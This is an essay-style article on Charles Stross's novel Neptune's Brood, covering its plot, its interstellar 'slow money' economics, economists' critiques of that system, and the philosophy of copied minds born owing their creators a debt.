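# Charles Stross's Neptune's Brood: slow money and copied minds in debt

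## The novel, its world and its plot

*Neptune's Brood* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Charles Stross about interstellar banking and fraud. Ace Books published it in the United States on 2 July 2013, a day after the British edition appeared. According to its British publisher, Orbit Books, it was shortlisted for the Locus Award and for the Hugo Award, which science fiction fans vote on each year. The 2014 Hugo went to Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice*. The story takes place around AD 7000, in the same universe as Stross's earlier novel *Saturn's Children* (2008), but it is set thousands of years later and has new characters, so readers can start with *Neptune's Brood*.

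Nearly everyone in Stross's novel is a metahuman, an artificial mind descended from the robots that once served humanity. Metahumans live in bodies built of artificial cells called mechanocytes, which work much as living cells do but withstand far harsher surroundings (Stoddard 2013, *Neptune's Brood*). According to io9's *Charles Stross' Neptune's Brood is the perfect book for our times*, a metahuman can have these cells reprogrammed for hard vacuum or the bottom of an ocean. Biological humans, whom the novel calls the Fragile, matter little in this world. They have died out repeatedly, and metahumans have brought them back three times.

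### Starships, beacons and soul chips

Nobody in the novel knows how to travel faster than light, and its economics depends on that limit. Starships cruise at about 1% of lightspeed. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, is about 4.4 light years away, so the trip there takes about 440 years (Stross rounds this up to nearly 500), and more distant systems take millennia to reach. A single mission costs at least a year's output of an entire solar system, which Stross puts at about $50 trillion in today's terms. He equates that with five or six years of American output, though about three is more accurate.

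A laser signal makes the same crossing in 4.4 years. Data, which in this world includes minds, can therefore travel a hundred times faster than matter. *Financing Starships*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, quotes the relevant passages of the novel. A starship carries only a skeleton crew, because a ship big enough for the millions of people a new star system needs would be impossible to pay for. The crew must build a beacon, a laser station that sends and receives data, money and minds. Once it is running, they can advertise for immigrants, receive them by laser and build bodies for them on the spot.

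The opening chapter follows one such journey. In *Neptune's Brood (Excerpt)* (Stross, 2013), the narrator's mind leaves a beacon near the star GJ 785 as a stream of data packets and arrives more than a decade later at Taj Beacon, on the edge of the Dojima System. The same trip by starship would have taken over a thousand years. The station spends months receiving the stream. It checks, decrypts and decompresses the data and writes the mind to soul chips, the devices that hold a mind inside a metahuman body. Technicians install the chips in a new body, built to resemble the old one from instructions in the transmission. A payment attached to the signal covers the bill.

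Whoever owns the beacon can charge what they like. The burghers of Taj Beacon scheme to stop anyone else in the system from building a rival. When a message arrives from the narrator's cousin, at least twelve years after it was sent, the station charges a further fee to release it. Nobody ships physical goods between stars, because none are worth the freight.

### How Stross came to write it

Stross had for years criticised enthusiasts for space colonies for never explaining who would pay. The novel grew out of that complaint, as he described in "Crib Sheet: Neptune's Brood", a September 2014 post on his blog. P2P Foundation Wiki's *Charles Stross on Slow, Fast, and Very Long-Term Cryptocurrencies* reproduces most of the post. Without an economic framework, he wrote, the only plausible motive left for settling the stars was religious fanaticism, and fanatics are not very engaging characters.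 He still included some in the Church of the Fragile, which ships biological humans out to the stars to die in large numbers. The Church is his joke about the argument that humanity must not keep all its eggs in one basket. To supply the economic framework, he gave the future several kinds of money. The most original is slow money, an interstellar currency backed by the debts of new colonies.

In 2011, when few people had heard of Bitcoin, Stross called the units of the novel's currency bitcoins because he judged the name just familiar enough to tell readers that it was a networked digital currency. The novel's joke about finance may be older. According to *Neptune's Brood, Charles Stross*, a review on Christian Sauvé's website, he had once pitched a sequel to his novel *Iron Sunrise* called "Space Pirates of KPMG", after the accounting firm, and reused the abandoned idea here.

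Midway through the first draft, Stross read *Debt: The First 5,000 Years* (2011) by the anthropologist David Graeber. Graeber argues that small societies run on remembered obligations between people who know each other, and that barter appears when a monetary system collapses and neighbours no longer trust one another. He rejects the account economists have given since Adam Smith, in which people first bartered and then invented money to make bartering easier. Stross threw away half of the first half of his manuscript and started it again. Graeber had given him a reason for colonies to exist. Founding one creates a colossal debt, and the easiest way for the colony to pay is to found colonies of its own and become their creditor.

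The finished novel opens with a quotation from Graeber, but readers disagree about how closely it follows him. The novelist Cory Doctorow, in Boing Boing's *Stross's Neptune's Brood*, called it the first novel he had read that tries to apply all of the lessons of *Debt*. Economic Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles. Neptune's Brood* (2016) denies that Stross was translating Graeber into fiction. Stoddard, reviewing for a society of libertarian science fiction readers, picked out two strongly doctrinal passages, one in which any society that enforces the payment of debts must have a repressive government, and another in which debt as such is slavery. He objected that a free society would then have to do without borrowing and capital markets altogether. That is a fair inference from the passages, but it is harder to say whether the plot supports them, especially in the ending.

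### Krina, Ana and Sondra

The narrator is Krina Alizond-114, a historian of accountancy who specialises in old frauds. The number marks her place in a lineage, a family of people copied with alterations from one original. Krina's original is Sondra Alizond-1, an immensely rich banker who, in Doctorow's account, secretly rules the starfaring society of New California. Sondra's copies are born owing her the cost of their creation and work off the debt in her financial business.

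Krina arrives at Taj Beacon on what looks like a scholar's tour. She plans to meet her sister Ana Graulle-90, another copy of Sondra, who has lived for over twenty years in a floating city on the water world of Shin-Tethys, but Ana has vanished. The planets are badly placed for a cheap passage, and a travel agent offers Krina a discount if she lets him amputate her legs to save mass. Instead, she signs on as a deckhand aboard a travelling chapel of the Church of the Fragile, under Deacon Dennett. Unknown to her, a double with her face has followed her through the beacon with orders to kill her. Its maker gave it human memories but no sense of self, believing that consciousness would only get in its way.

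Pirates then seize the chapel. They turn out to be life insurance underwriters who also trace missing people, and their bat-like leader, Count Rudi ("count" is short for "accountant"), is looking for Ana because he sold her a policy. On Shin-Tethys, where the ocean is hundreds of kilometres deep, Krina falls into the hands of one group after another. She takes on a mermaid's body and meets a petulant undersea monarch and a society of communist squid who mine uranium from natural reactors on the sea floor. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Neptune's Brood* faults Krina for spending most of the book reacting to events. She does, but her captures also let her see the planet.

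Krina has not been candid about her errand. The novelist Paul McAuley, in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Neptune's Brood by Charles Stross*, explains what the novel gradually reveals, which is that Krina and Ana belong to a small cabal of sisters who have uncovered the fraud that made Sondra rich, and that Sondra sent the assassin. Krina and Ana each have half of a financial instrument called the Atlantis Carnet. Ana found hers, and Krina's was stolen from Sondra's bank. Matt Hilliard, writing in Strange Horizons, compares the halves to two pieces of a treasure map. They are the two encrypted parts of an unfinished transfer of slow money, begun about two thousand years ago. Together they would let the holder claim a sum that the publisher describes as large enough to bring down civilisations.

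### The FTL fraud and the lost colony

Krina's academic specialty is the faster-than-light (FTL) fraud, in which a swindler claims to have an FTL drive, or to be close to one, and collects money from people who want a share. Steffen explains that the fraud keeps working because nobody in this universe has built an FTL drive or proved that one is impossible. Distance must help too. If the claim comes from a colony twelve light years away, a question and its answer take twenty-four years, and a starship sent to inspect the laboratory takes twelve hundred. Doctorow describes the scheme as both an advance-fee fraud, where the victim pays now for a fortune that never arrives, and a kind of Ponzi scheme, where early investors are paid with later investors' money. The first description fits better, because the swindler is selling a rumour about a future invention.

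The rumour is frightening as well as tempting, because a real faster-than-light drive would wreck interstellar finance. Stross gives interstellar trade its own currency because the economies of different stars barely touch. No goods are worth shipping, so one system's cash is useless in the next. Fast, cheap ships would join those economies together. They would also make colonies cheap to found, and the old colonies are counting on large debts from new ones to pay their own. The currency's security also depends on the light-speed limit, since each transfer needs the signature of a bank in a third star system, which neither party could reach before the signal without a faster-than-light ship. Anyone rich in slow money who believes the rumour therefore has good reason to get rid of the money before the news spreads, and a swindler who knows the rumour is false can profit from the panic.

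Atlantis was the greatest case. Kirkus Reviews' *Neptune's Brood* describes a supposedly scientific colony, founded to develop a faster-than-light drive, that collapsed and left behind a huge amount of slow money for anyone who could prove ownership. In a passage quoted in Bureau 42, the colony works for half a century as if at war, then falls silent on the eve of a widely publicised announcement. Two expeditions went to find out why and also fell silent. A depression followed that people still remember two thousand years later. For much of the book, the natural working conclusion is that Atlantis was an enormous FTL fraud and that Sondra was among those who got away with the money. McAuley writes that she and others exploited a flaw in the system that pays for colonies.

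### The ending

The last part of the book overturns that conclusion. Liz Bourke, in Reactor's *A review of Charles Stross' Neptune's Brood*, reveals that Atlantis was not exactly a scam. The colony had found something that was "not FTL travel" but "almost as useful". Most reviewers avoid saying what it was, but one reader's review on Goodreads' *Neptune's Brood* page mentions that material objects become able to travel at lightspeed, which only data could do for most of the story.

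That would cut the voyage to Alpha Centauri from about 440 years to about four and a half. It would not let anyone outrun a signal, so the distant bank's signature ought to remain as safe as before. But it would end the isolation of each star's economy and perhaps the crushing price of a new colony, which is enough to ruin a currency backed by colonial debt. Hilliard says outright that the breakthrough destroys the slow economy while interstellar travel continues. The breakthrough also makes the crime look worse, because silencing a colony with a working device the night before it could tell anyone was very convenient for people whose fortunes were in slow money. Bourke calls the whole affair murderous.

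Krina finally confronts Sondra, and Sondra loses. The scene is short, and the novel ends almost immediately afterwards. McAuley thought the confrontation cursory, though he found the outcome "both clever and world-changing". Bourke felt that the revelation came too easily after so much misdirection, and pointed out that the emotional climax, between Krina and Ana, comes some way earlier. Steffen was harsher, calling the ending a deus ex machina from an author who had written himself into a corner.

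Stross agrees with them. In the "Crib Sheet" he apologised for the ending, which he wrote "isn't up to snuff". He had twelve months to write the book, lost a couple of them because of Graeber and had to start again, and could not spare another year or two for polishing. Elsewhere, in a remark quoted in Economic Science Fiction, he gave a different reason, that he could not find an ending that "repudiated the entire framework of inherited debt" without climbing on a soapbox. More time would not obviously have solved that problem. Hilliard shows why such an ending is hard to find. The only factions that Stross portrays sympathetically live outside the slow money system or are trying to destroy it, yet without that system the settling of new stars, and perhaps all travel between them, would probably stop. Hilliard calls the discovery on Atlantis "the easy way out" because it spares Stross the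 choice.

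## How slow money works and how it pays for colonies

### Fast, medium and slow money

Metahumans use three kinds of money, which differ in how far and how long they keep their value. Fast money is cash, which works only inside one closely connected economy that can be smaller than a star system. Stross explains in the post on P2P Foundation Wiki that cash does not even pass between the moons of different gas giants, because no goods are worth shipping that far. Medium money is the currency for lasting assets, such as houses, space elevators and the remaking of planets. He points out that you can't take a thousandth of your house to the supermarket, but the house may hold its value for centuries, and its owner can wait out a slump in the cash economy.

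Cash and houses are not much use to someone who moves to another star. Hilliard writes in Strange Horizons that by the time the owner gets there, inflation may have made the cash worthless and the house may have burned down. Slow money avoids both problems because it is backed by the debt that a whole colony owes for its own founding.

A slow dollar is worth an enormous amount. A travel agent tells Krina that a tenth of a slow cent would rent her a month in the grandest lodgings around, and the narrator prices a starship at millions of slow dollars. A rough conversion, which is not Stross's, suggests that these figures are consistent. If a ship costs $50 trillion in today's money, or five million slow dollars, a slow dollar is worth about $10 million and the month's rent is $10,000. Kirkus Reviews likewise puts slow money at millions of times the value of cash. Krina, who is pretending to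 be destitute, has 7.02 slow dollars on her soul chips, or about $70 million at that rate.

### A transfer between three stars

Slow money is slow because a bank in a third star system has to sign every transfer. Suppose banks A, B and C are in systems ten light years from one another, and A wants to pay B.

- **Year 0:** Bank A signs the payment and sends it to B by laser.
- **Year 10:** Bank B receives the payment but cannot spend it yet. It sends C a request for a signature.
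- **Year 20:** Bank C checks that A has not already paid the same money to someone else, signs, and sends the signature to B.
- **Year 30:** Bank B receives the signature, and the money is finally its own.

The money has taken thirty years to cross ten light years, which is a third of the speed of light, the top speed Stross gives. He does not specify the order of the messages in his post, but it affects the speed. If A sent the payment through C, it would reach B already signed after twenty years, at half the speed of light. The positions of the stars also matter, since the original sequence would take only twelve years if C were one light year from B. A third of the speed of light is therefore the limit only when the signing bank is at least as far from the receiver as the sender is.

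The signature guards against double-spending, the basic weakness of digital money. Because digital money is data, anyone can copy it. Without C, bank A could send the same dollar to B and to a fourth bank, and the two might not find out for decades. The protection works only if both recipients have to ask the same third bank, so somebody must decide in advance which bank signs for which money. Stross does not explain in his post who does that. A reader commenting at joeyh.name fairly called the details "slightly murky".

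Stross compares slow money to Digicash, the electronic money developed by the cryptographer David Chaum. JLW (2016), in *Ryman, Geoff. Air*, a page of the Economic Science Fiction blog, counts Digicash among the centralised systems that came before Bitcoin. Customers withdrew digital coins signed by the bank, and a shop that received a coin sent it to the bank, which checked that nobody had spent it before. Slow money keeps the trusted signer but has no single central bank. Any party can act as a banker if another bank signs its payments. Chaum also designed his coins so that the bank could not trace who had spent them, whereas a slow dollar is signed by its owner's mind, which makes it difficult to steal but not very anonymous.

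The novel calls these units bitcoins, but slow money is close to the opposite of Bitcoin in how it handles trust. In *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, Satoshi Nakamoto (2008) announced a currency with "no mint or other trusted parties". The abstract of Nakamoto's paper, *Bitcoin*, argues that digital cash loses its main benefits if it still needs a trusted third party to stop double-spending. Bitcoin relies instead on a network of computers that keep a shared record of payments. Adding to the record takes so much computing work that rewriting it is impractical, and if two versions conflict, the network accepts the longer one. *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* (2011) calls Bitcoin's sacrifices for decentralisation "profoundly ugly", though practical.

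Bitcoin would not be practical between stars, because computers ten light years apart would each extend their own version of the record for ten years before hearing from the other, and then one side would have to discard ten years of payments. Stross also had political reasons to keep the banks. In December 2013 he wrote that Bitcoin looked like a weapon against central banks, intended to make it harder for states to collect taxes and monitor payments (quoted in Gruber 2013).

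### What Krina pays for not waiting

As soon as she reaches Taj Beacon, Krina changes a couple of slow cents into cash and loses 92% of their value. The issuing bank would have paid in full, but settlement would have taken nearly a billion seconds, or about 32 years (Stross, opening chapter).

Stross doesn't give the implied annual rate, but it is easy to work out. A dealer who pays 8 for something that will be worth 100 in 31.7 years multiplies his money by 12.5, and the 31.7th root of 12.5 is about 1.083, so Krina is paying about 8.3% a year. She calls the exchange rate usurious, but most credit cards charge more than that. Part of the 8.3% must be the dealer's profit, at a station whose owners work hard to keep out competitors, so the price of the waiting alone is lower.

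The long settlement delay protects the record of who owns slow money, but it does much less to protect the price. io9 attributes slow money's stability to how hard it is to spend, and a reader on the Orion's Arm forum thought the delay made it immune to inflation and financial fraud. But a holder who wants to get out can sell immediately to a dealer who will wait for the settlement, as Krina did. Bad news about a colony travels at the speed of light, three times as fast as the money, and everyone would be looking for a dealer on the day it arrived. The depression that followed the silence of Atlantis suggests that something like this can happen.

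Economic Science Fiction discusses whether slow money is just money with low liquidity, the ease with which an owner can turn an asset into purchasing power. Economists rank assets by liquidity, with cash at the top and a stolen painting near the bottom. According to the blog, this single scale hides the fact that the ease depends on who owns the asset and what they want to turn it into. Slow money, which people use to pay for starships and colonies but not for dinner, may belong to what anthropologists call a separate sphere of exchange, a set of things that people trade for one another but not readily for anything outside it.

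Slow money is only illiquid for Krina, since she can buy dinner with it if she accepts the loss. But a colony in debt to another star can't satisfy its creditors with any amount of local cash, and no dealer can exchange all that cash for slow money unless somebody in the system has earned some. The blog's suggestion seems right in the colony's case.

### How a colony pays its debts

A colony starts in debt for the ship that brought its founders. It then borrows more, because the crew cannot have brought every skill and design it will need. Economic Science Fiction quotes a passage in which the narrator explains that no neighbour will beam over libraries of designs and cohorts of experts without expecting something in return. The colony can hope for a trade surplus only once its population can support its own schools, research and industry. That may take centuries, and paying off the debt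 can take millennia.

If the interest rate on slow money is annual, a colony's debt takes so long to repay because of the size of the original loan, not the interest. The narrator gives the rate as 0.001% and says that it "really racks up over a few centuries". At 0.001% a year, a debt of 1,000 slow dollars would grow to only 1,003 in 300 years and would need about 69,000 years to double, though these calculations are not Stross's. A daily rate of 0.001% would fit the remark, since the debt would then triple in 300 years, but lenders normally quote interest by the year.

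A young colony also has unusual difficulty paying its debts. Nothing it mines, grows or builds is worth carrying to its creditors. It can sell them data, but it has little that older systems lack. It can, however, spend a year or more of its output on a starship to found a colony of its own. Suppose it owes its mother system 10 million slow dollars and founds a daughter colony that owes it the same amount. It can then pass the daughter's debt to its creditors. The ship has turned local labour into something that people light years away will accept as payment. Stross compares this to banks using the loans they have made as backing for new money.

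Hilliard finds another motive for funding colonies in the novel's concentration of wealth. One character says that only founding a new solar system or two could realistically use up the largest fortunes. The rich therefore have a reason to pay for colonies even when the profit is doubtful.

The chain can continue only if most colonies survive and become rich enough to build ships, ships stay expensive, and creditors keep accepting claims on places they will never visit. Above all, there must be empty systems left to settle. If every colony founded two more, the thirty-seventh generation alone would need over 130 billion stars, roughly as many as the Milky Way contains. Colonies near the centre of settled space would run out of room much earlier, because their own creditors and debtors would occupy every system within reach.

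### Would anyone finance a starship this way?

The economists Paul Krugman and Alex Tabarrok praised the novel for its economic realism. Hanson enjoyed it too, but he could find nobody criticising its economics, so he criticised them himself in "Financing Starships" on Overcoming Bias. Several of his objections are strong, and some of the readers' replies solve one problem by making another worse.

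The faster technology improves, the less sense it makes to buy equipment that has to last for centuries, such as a starship that travels at 1% of lightspeed. An investor would do better to wait for a faster model. One reader gave a good answer to this objection, at least for ships, by pointing out that people this far in the future still use conventional drives, so progress in propulsion must have run into diminishing returns. Stoddard's review supports this answer, since it describes a world where radical innovations are centuries apart.

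Stagnation makes a ship a sensible purchase, but it also leaves the colony with less to sell to repay its investors. Hanson calls the arrangement a Ponzi scheme and doubts that shares in future ships are enough to repay the people who funded earlier ones. At some point a colony has to send its creditors something they want for its own sake. It could send news, stories and inventions by laser, but he argues that these will never be worth much compared with the cost of a starship if invention is slow.

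Another reader answered the Ponzi charge by pointing out that the star systems really do get built, and would still be there if slow money collapsed. This is an important difference from an ordinary swindle, but it mostly benefits the people who live in the new systems. Creditors could still lose their money, as lenders do in a property crash even though the houses remain. Creditors can at least use slow money to buy the labour of a copied mind from another star, so it has some use besides paying for more ships. It is hard to say whether that trade could be large enough to support the whole system.

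Hanson next asks why anyone is leaving. The systems in the novel still have plenty of room, and he argues that while an economy can grow at home, investing there should return more than spending a fortune to deliver a tiny amount of equipment to another star. The reply under his post compares starships to land outside a growing city. Speculators buy such land while lots downtown are still empty because they are prepared to wait, and practically immortal people can wait for millennia.

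The comparison leaves out compound growth. Money that earns 1% a year at home grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand years, so a colony that takes that long to pay off has to return about 21,000 times the investment to match it. Patience alone is therefore no reason to invest in a colony rather than at home. The better defence, in Hilliard's quotation, is that the very rich have run out of other things to do with their money, but if so, investment at home can't be as rewarding as Hanson assumes.

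Hanson also thinks that the novel has the payments for migration backwards. People in crowded systems would pay a lot to reach a place with spare resources, and would learn useful skills to get a discount, so colonies would not need to go into debt to attract them. The reader who had defended the land speculators replied that migrants are leaving comfortable, productive worlds and may lose centuries of progress if the colony fails. A colony therefore has to pay them to come, just as a start-up has to offer bonuses and shares to people with good jobs elsewhere. This reply answers Hanson's point, because he himself says that the old systems are not crowded. But it also strengthens his previous objection, because if life at home is so good that migrants need paying to leave, investors have less reason to send a ship.

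Even if the ship flies, Hanson sees no reason to finance it with debt rather than equity, a share in whatever the colony earns. A reader observed that Graeber's history makes the line between debt and equity less clear than it looks in law, which is true but does not explain the preference for debt. Distance may explain it better. A lender who is owed a fixed sum mainly needs to know whether it has arrived, while a shareholder needs to know how much the colony has earned, and getting an answer from accountants ten light years away takes twenty years.

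Hanson adds that if passengers buy their tickets in the system that launched the ship, the investors can collect there without the elaborate signatures or separate currency. He is right about tickets, but a colony also has to buy designs and experts from other neighbours, and those payments still have to cross between stars.

### Interest over time and over distance

Hanson's last objection leads to one way of making sense of the tiny interest rate. An interest rate is a price for giving something up here and now to get something at a later date or in a more distant place. Waiting normally earns a positive return, but distance can reduce it, because goods cost more the further they are from the long-settled centre.

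Suppose investments at home earn 1% a year and the frontier advances one light year per century. In a hundred years, 100 dollars become 270. If the same goods cost 2.7 times as much one light year further out, the investor can buy there only what 100 dollars would have bought at home, and has earned no real return. Hanson suggests that slow money pays close to zero because colonies further and further out repay it, so the place of repayment moves outward at about the speed of the frontier. Someone who stays in one place could still earn much more, so Krina's 8.3% at Taj Beacon and the narrator's 0.001% need not contradict each other.

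In 1978, decades before the novel, Krugman looked at a related problem for fun. *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, which he published in 2010, imagines merchants who trade between Earth and a planet called Trantor at nearly the speed of light. Less time passes on board than on the planets, so a merchant could calculate the interest on his cargo using either ship time or planet time. Krugman and Stross later gave a joint interview at the 2009 World Science Fiction Convention, and Marginal Revolution's *Krugman and Stross* (2009) recommended the interview.

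Krugman's first theorem is that interest on goods in transit should be calculated by the planets' clocks, not the ship's. The merchant could have bought a bond at home instead, and it would have earned interest by home time. At the speed of Stross's starships the choice of clock hardly matters, because the ship's clock falls behind by only about eight days on the 440-year trip to Alpha Centauri. It matters a great deal to metahumans who travel by laser, because they experience no time on the way while their debts keep growing by the planets' clocks.

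The same reasoning explains why nobody in the novel ships goods. Even if freight costs nothing, Krugman finds that the waiting raises the price of imports relative to local goods by a factor of (1 + r)^(2N), where r is the annual interest rate and N is the length of the voyage in years. A ship travelling at 1% of lightspeed between stars ten light years apart takes 1,000 years each way, so at 1% interest the factor is about 440 million.

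His second theorem is that competition makes interest rates equal on both planets, although prices differ. A Trantorian can ship goods to Earth, invest the proceeds there for K years, then buy Earth goods and ship them home. Competition should make this exactly as profitable as holding Trantorian bonds for the whole 2N + K years. The price difference already accounts for growth during the two N-year voyages, (1 + r*)^2N. Cancelling that term leaves (1 + r*)^K = (1 + r)^K, where r* is Trantor's interest rate and r is Earth's, so the two rates are equal.

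The proof assumes that traders can move goods in both directions, with perfect foresight and competitive shipping. Stross's metahumans can trade only data and slow money, and whoever owns the beacon sets the terms. Rates could therefore differ widely for centuries, which may be why Krina's relatives would have given her a better deal than anyone at Taj Beacon.

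## Copied persons who are born in debt

A new metahuman starts life much as a new colony does, owing a large sum to whoever paid for its creation.

### From original to copy

Metahumans have sex but reproduce by copying. The parent forks its own mind, and someone edits the copy, which becomes a separate person. Kara.Reviews mentions "little alterations here and there", and Hilliard, in Strange Horizons, thought it sounded like copying a file and opening it in an editor. The edited mind goes into a newly built body, and the new person starts life in debt.

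The edits make Krina and Ana sisters rather than duplicates. Krina calls another copy from her lineage a sib, and describes her cousin Andrea as a sib of a different generation, which suggests the lineage grows in batches.

Kara.Reviews asks why skilled people are worth paying for when a colony could presumably buy a pirated copy of them. A bank that could run a stolen copy of an accountant would have little reason to raise one of its own, so there must be some law or lock against unlicensed copying.

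The novel calls this bill the debt of instantiation. It is an exact sum, recognised in law, and it bears interest. Hilliard stresses that it is not a vague feeling of obligation to a parent. Krina needed decades of hard work to pay hers. Customs vary between lineages, but a copy who has cleared the debt is generally free to leave. Sondra herself did so centuries earlier, according to Kara.Reviews, which calls the arrangement "indentured neoteny" (neoteny is the persistence of juvenile features in an adult).

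Interest could easily outgrow the original sum, because a copy earns little or nothing while growing up. Over a twenty-year childhood, a debt would grow almost fivefold at the 8.3% a year that Krina in effect pays at Taj Beacon, but only by 0.02% at slow money's rate of 0.001%. Stross may have had neither rate in mind for the debt of instantiation, but if the rate is tiny, the original debt must be enormous to keep a banker's daughter working for decades.

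Krina resents Sondra, but she often softens her account of her childhood with remarks like "I wouldn't want to mislead you into thinking we were harshly exploited". Hilliard thinks readers should judge more severely than Krina does, because debt has made her world grim and heartless and has given nearly all the wealth and power to those who control finance. McAuley writes in the Los Angeles Review of Books that children work for their parents as "indentured slaves".

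### Hired copies, slave chips and a killer without a self

Stross's metahumans also have ways of getting work out of a mind that differ from Krina's debt in who agrees to the terms. In a passage that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, the narrator imagines hiring someone in another star system, who would lend her a copy of their soul as indentured labour for a decade or two. The original agrees to the terms and the copy does the work, but the copy remembers agreeing because the two were the same person until the fork.

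That memory may not console the copy for long, because after the fork there are two people, and unless they have arranged otherwise, the fee belongs to the one who stayed at home. Slow money also delays the fee. Suppose the two systems and the signing bank are ten light years from one another, and the employer pays when the copy arrives. The payment takes thirty years to settle, so a copy on a twenty-year contract would finish ten years before its original could spend the money.

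A slave chip puts a metahuman under someone else's control without any agreement. In a passage quoted in Bureau 42, Krina explains that many polities forbid private ownership of a fully configured slave chip, and that governments tend to keep a monopoly on them, "much like other forms of violence". By then the pirate underwriters have captured her, and she decides that she should not be surprised to find such practices among them. A debt, by contrast, leaves the debtor's will intact and gives her a reason to pay, since she can leave once she has.

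The assassin who follows Krina has no will of that kind. In the opening chapter, Krina explains that most people are autonomes, meaning "self-owning, self-directed, conscious". The assassin isn't one, because it was built without a sense of self. It can't long to be free, so nobody would gain anything by charging it for its own creation.

Krina has already paid off her debt when she describes herself as an autonome, or self-owning person. The term would have been awkward earlier, when a creditor had first claim on decades of her work. Self-ownership is also insecure in this world, since slavers do business at Taj Beacon alongside loan sharks and labour brokers.

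### Was it debt bondage?

Under the United Nations' *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery* (1956), debt bondage can arise when a debtor pledges his own labour, or that of someone under his control, as security for a debt. The pledge creates bondage if the reasonable value of the work does not go towards paying off the debt, or if the length and nature of the work are not limited and defined.

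Krina's work reduced her debt, and she eventually cleared it. But how work is "reasonably valued" matters a great deal when the lender is also the employer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy owes $1 million at 5% interest and does work worth $100,000 a year. If Sondra credits the full value, the copy is free in about fourteen years. If she credits $60,000, it takes about thirty-seven years, and at $50,000 the copy is never free because the payments cover only the interest. A copy could therefore serve for decades whether Sondra's accounts are honest or crooked, and readers have little reason to trust her bookkeeping.

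The length of the service was less clearly limited. Indentured servants in the American colonies usually signed up for a set number of years. Krina's service ended when the balance reached zero, so the end date depended on her wages and the interest rate. A court might accept that as a limit if the wages were fair, but not if Sondra could postpone the date by paying her less.

Under the definition, the debtor would also have to make the pledge, and Krina made none. Sondra decided on the expense, spent the money and named Krina as the borrower. The definition would cover a father who pledges the work of a son under his control for his own debt, but Sondra is the creditor. Another clause covers parents who hand over a child under 18 for someone else to exploit, but Sondra keeps her children in the family firm.

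Read literally, the United Nations treaty might not cover Krina because she never agreed to her debt, which makes her position worse. The treaty's typical victim has agreed to something. That agreement is no excuse, since the treaty makes it a crime even to induce people to place themselves in debt bondage, and the wrong lies in the terms. If Sondra kept honest accounts, Krina's terms look more like indenture than bondage. But unlike an indentured servant, Krina did not exist when her terms were set, so she could not have agreed to them, however fair they were.

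### Does Krina gain by existing?

Sondra could argue that she would not have made Krina without the debt, and that Krina seems to find her life worth living. Hanson defends the general principle in Overcoming Bias' *How To Pay To Exist*, arguing that a creature should exist if it would want to exist and can pay for itself. He thinks any other rule would leave such creatures unmade or create others who burden everyone else. When some libertarians told him that nobody should ever be born in debt, he suspected them of "arrogant presumption that our ways must be best".

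The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a crueller case of the same kind in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). A couple sign a contract with a wealthy man, who pays them $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. The child suffers, but its life is still worth living. Kavka calls the couple's conduct outrageous, yet it is hard to say whom they have harmed. If they had refused the contract, the enslaved child would almost certainly never have existed, because any child they had instead would have been conceived at a different moment, from a different egg or sperm.

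The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains the general problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Many people believe that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and also that it is wrong to create people in avoidably poor conditions. These beliefs conflict whenever better conditions would have meant creating different people.

Stross doesn't compare Krina with Kavka's child, and copying makes an important difference between the two cases. Unlike Kavka's child, Krina could have had a better life. Sondra could have created the same person without the debt by forking the same mind, making the same edits, building the same body and charging nothing.

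Sondra can reply that she would never have made a copy for nothing. Two philosophers who are otherwise on her side seem to disagree about whether that excuses her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of David Heyd's remarks imply that people who are free not to create someone can't make things worse for that person by creating them in a poor condition, even if they could have given the same person a better one. David Boonin's defence covers only flaws that the person could not have existed without. Krina could have existed without her debt, so Boonin's argument does not help Sondra. Heyd's might, but it would equally excuse a maker who left a copy in constant pain that one more edit would have removed, which is very hard to accept.

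Making Krina and collecting from her are separate acts. By the time she starts work she already exists, and cancelling the debt would plainly make her better off. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a man who owns a robot with a fully human mind. The robot costs $10 a month to maintain, and he decides to switch it off and spend the money on a magazine subscription. When it protests, he tells it to be thankful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to parents who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. They write that the boy in some sense owes his parents his existence, but that this is "not a callable debt".

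Sondra wants repayment, not Krina's life, so the example does not settle her case. But Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue that people who deliberately create such a mind take on a duty to support it, or at least to send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. The creators' power to choose its features adds to the duty. If that is right, the debt of instantiation places an obligation on the created mind that belongs to its creator.

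An act can also wrong someone it benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example used by James Woodward, in which a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it was still wrong. If people have a right not to be born into servitude, Sondra violated Krina's right even if Krina benefited overall.

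Parfit doubted that such a right counts for much when its holder has no regrets, since we might reasonably treat her as having waived it. Krina's mild words about her childhood could be taken as a waiver, but Sondra had the chance to edit Krina's mind. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. They fear that demand for unusually compliant minds could lead one such mind to copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". If Sondra did edit her daughters for compliance, it failed with at least two of them, who are plotting against her.

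A right not to be born in debt may also forbid too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an enslaved couple whose child is certain to be born a slave. It seems harsh to say that they do wrong by having the child. A metahuman who has only just paid off her own debt, and can't afford to give a copy its body for free, is in a similar but less severe position.

An account based on exploitation, which the encyclopedia credits to Liberto, handles both cases better. The enslaved couple take no unfair advantage of their child, and the poor metahuman only passes on a cost she can't afford. Sondra could have paid for the whole lineage out of her fortune, but she chose to get decades of skilled work from people who had no chance to bargain. This account seems to best explain what is wrong with Krina's upbringing, and it makes Sondra's wealth and her terms matter as much as the debt.

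### Is all debt slavery?

One of the passages that Stoddard objected to goes much further and treats all debt as slavery. Stoddard replied that a society without debt would have no borrowing and no capital markets. That is a good answer to such a broad claim, but a weaker argument against banning only debts that the debtor never agreed to. Such a ban would cancel the debts of people like Krina, but others could still borrow to buy a house or start a business, and investors could still trade those loans.

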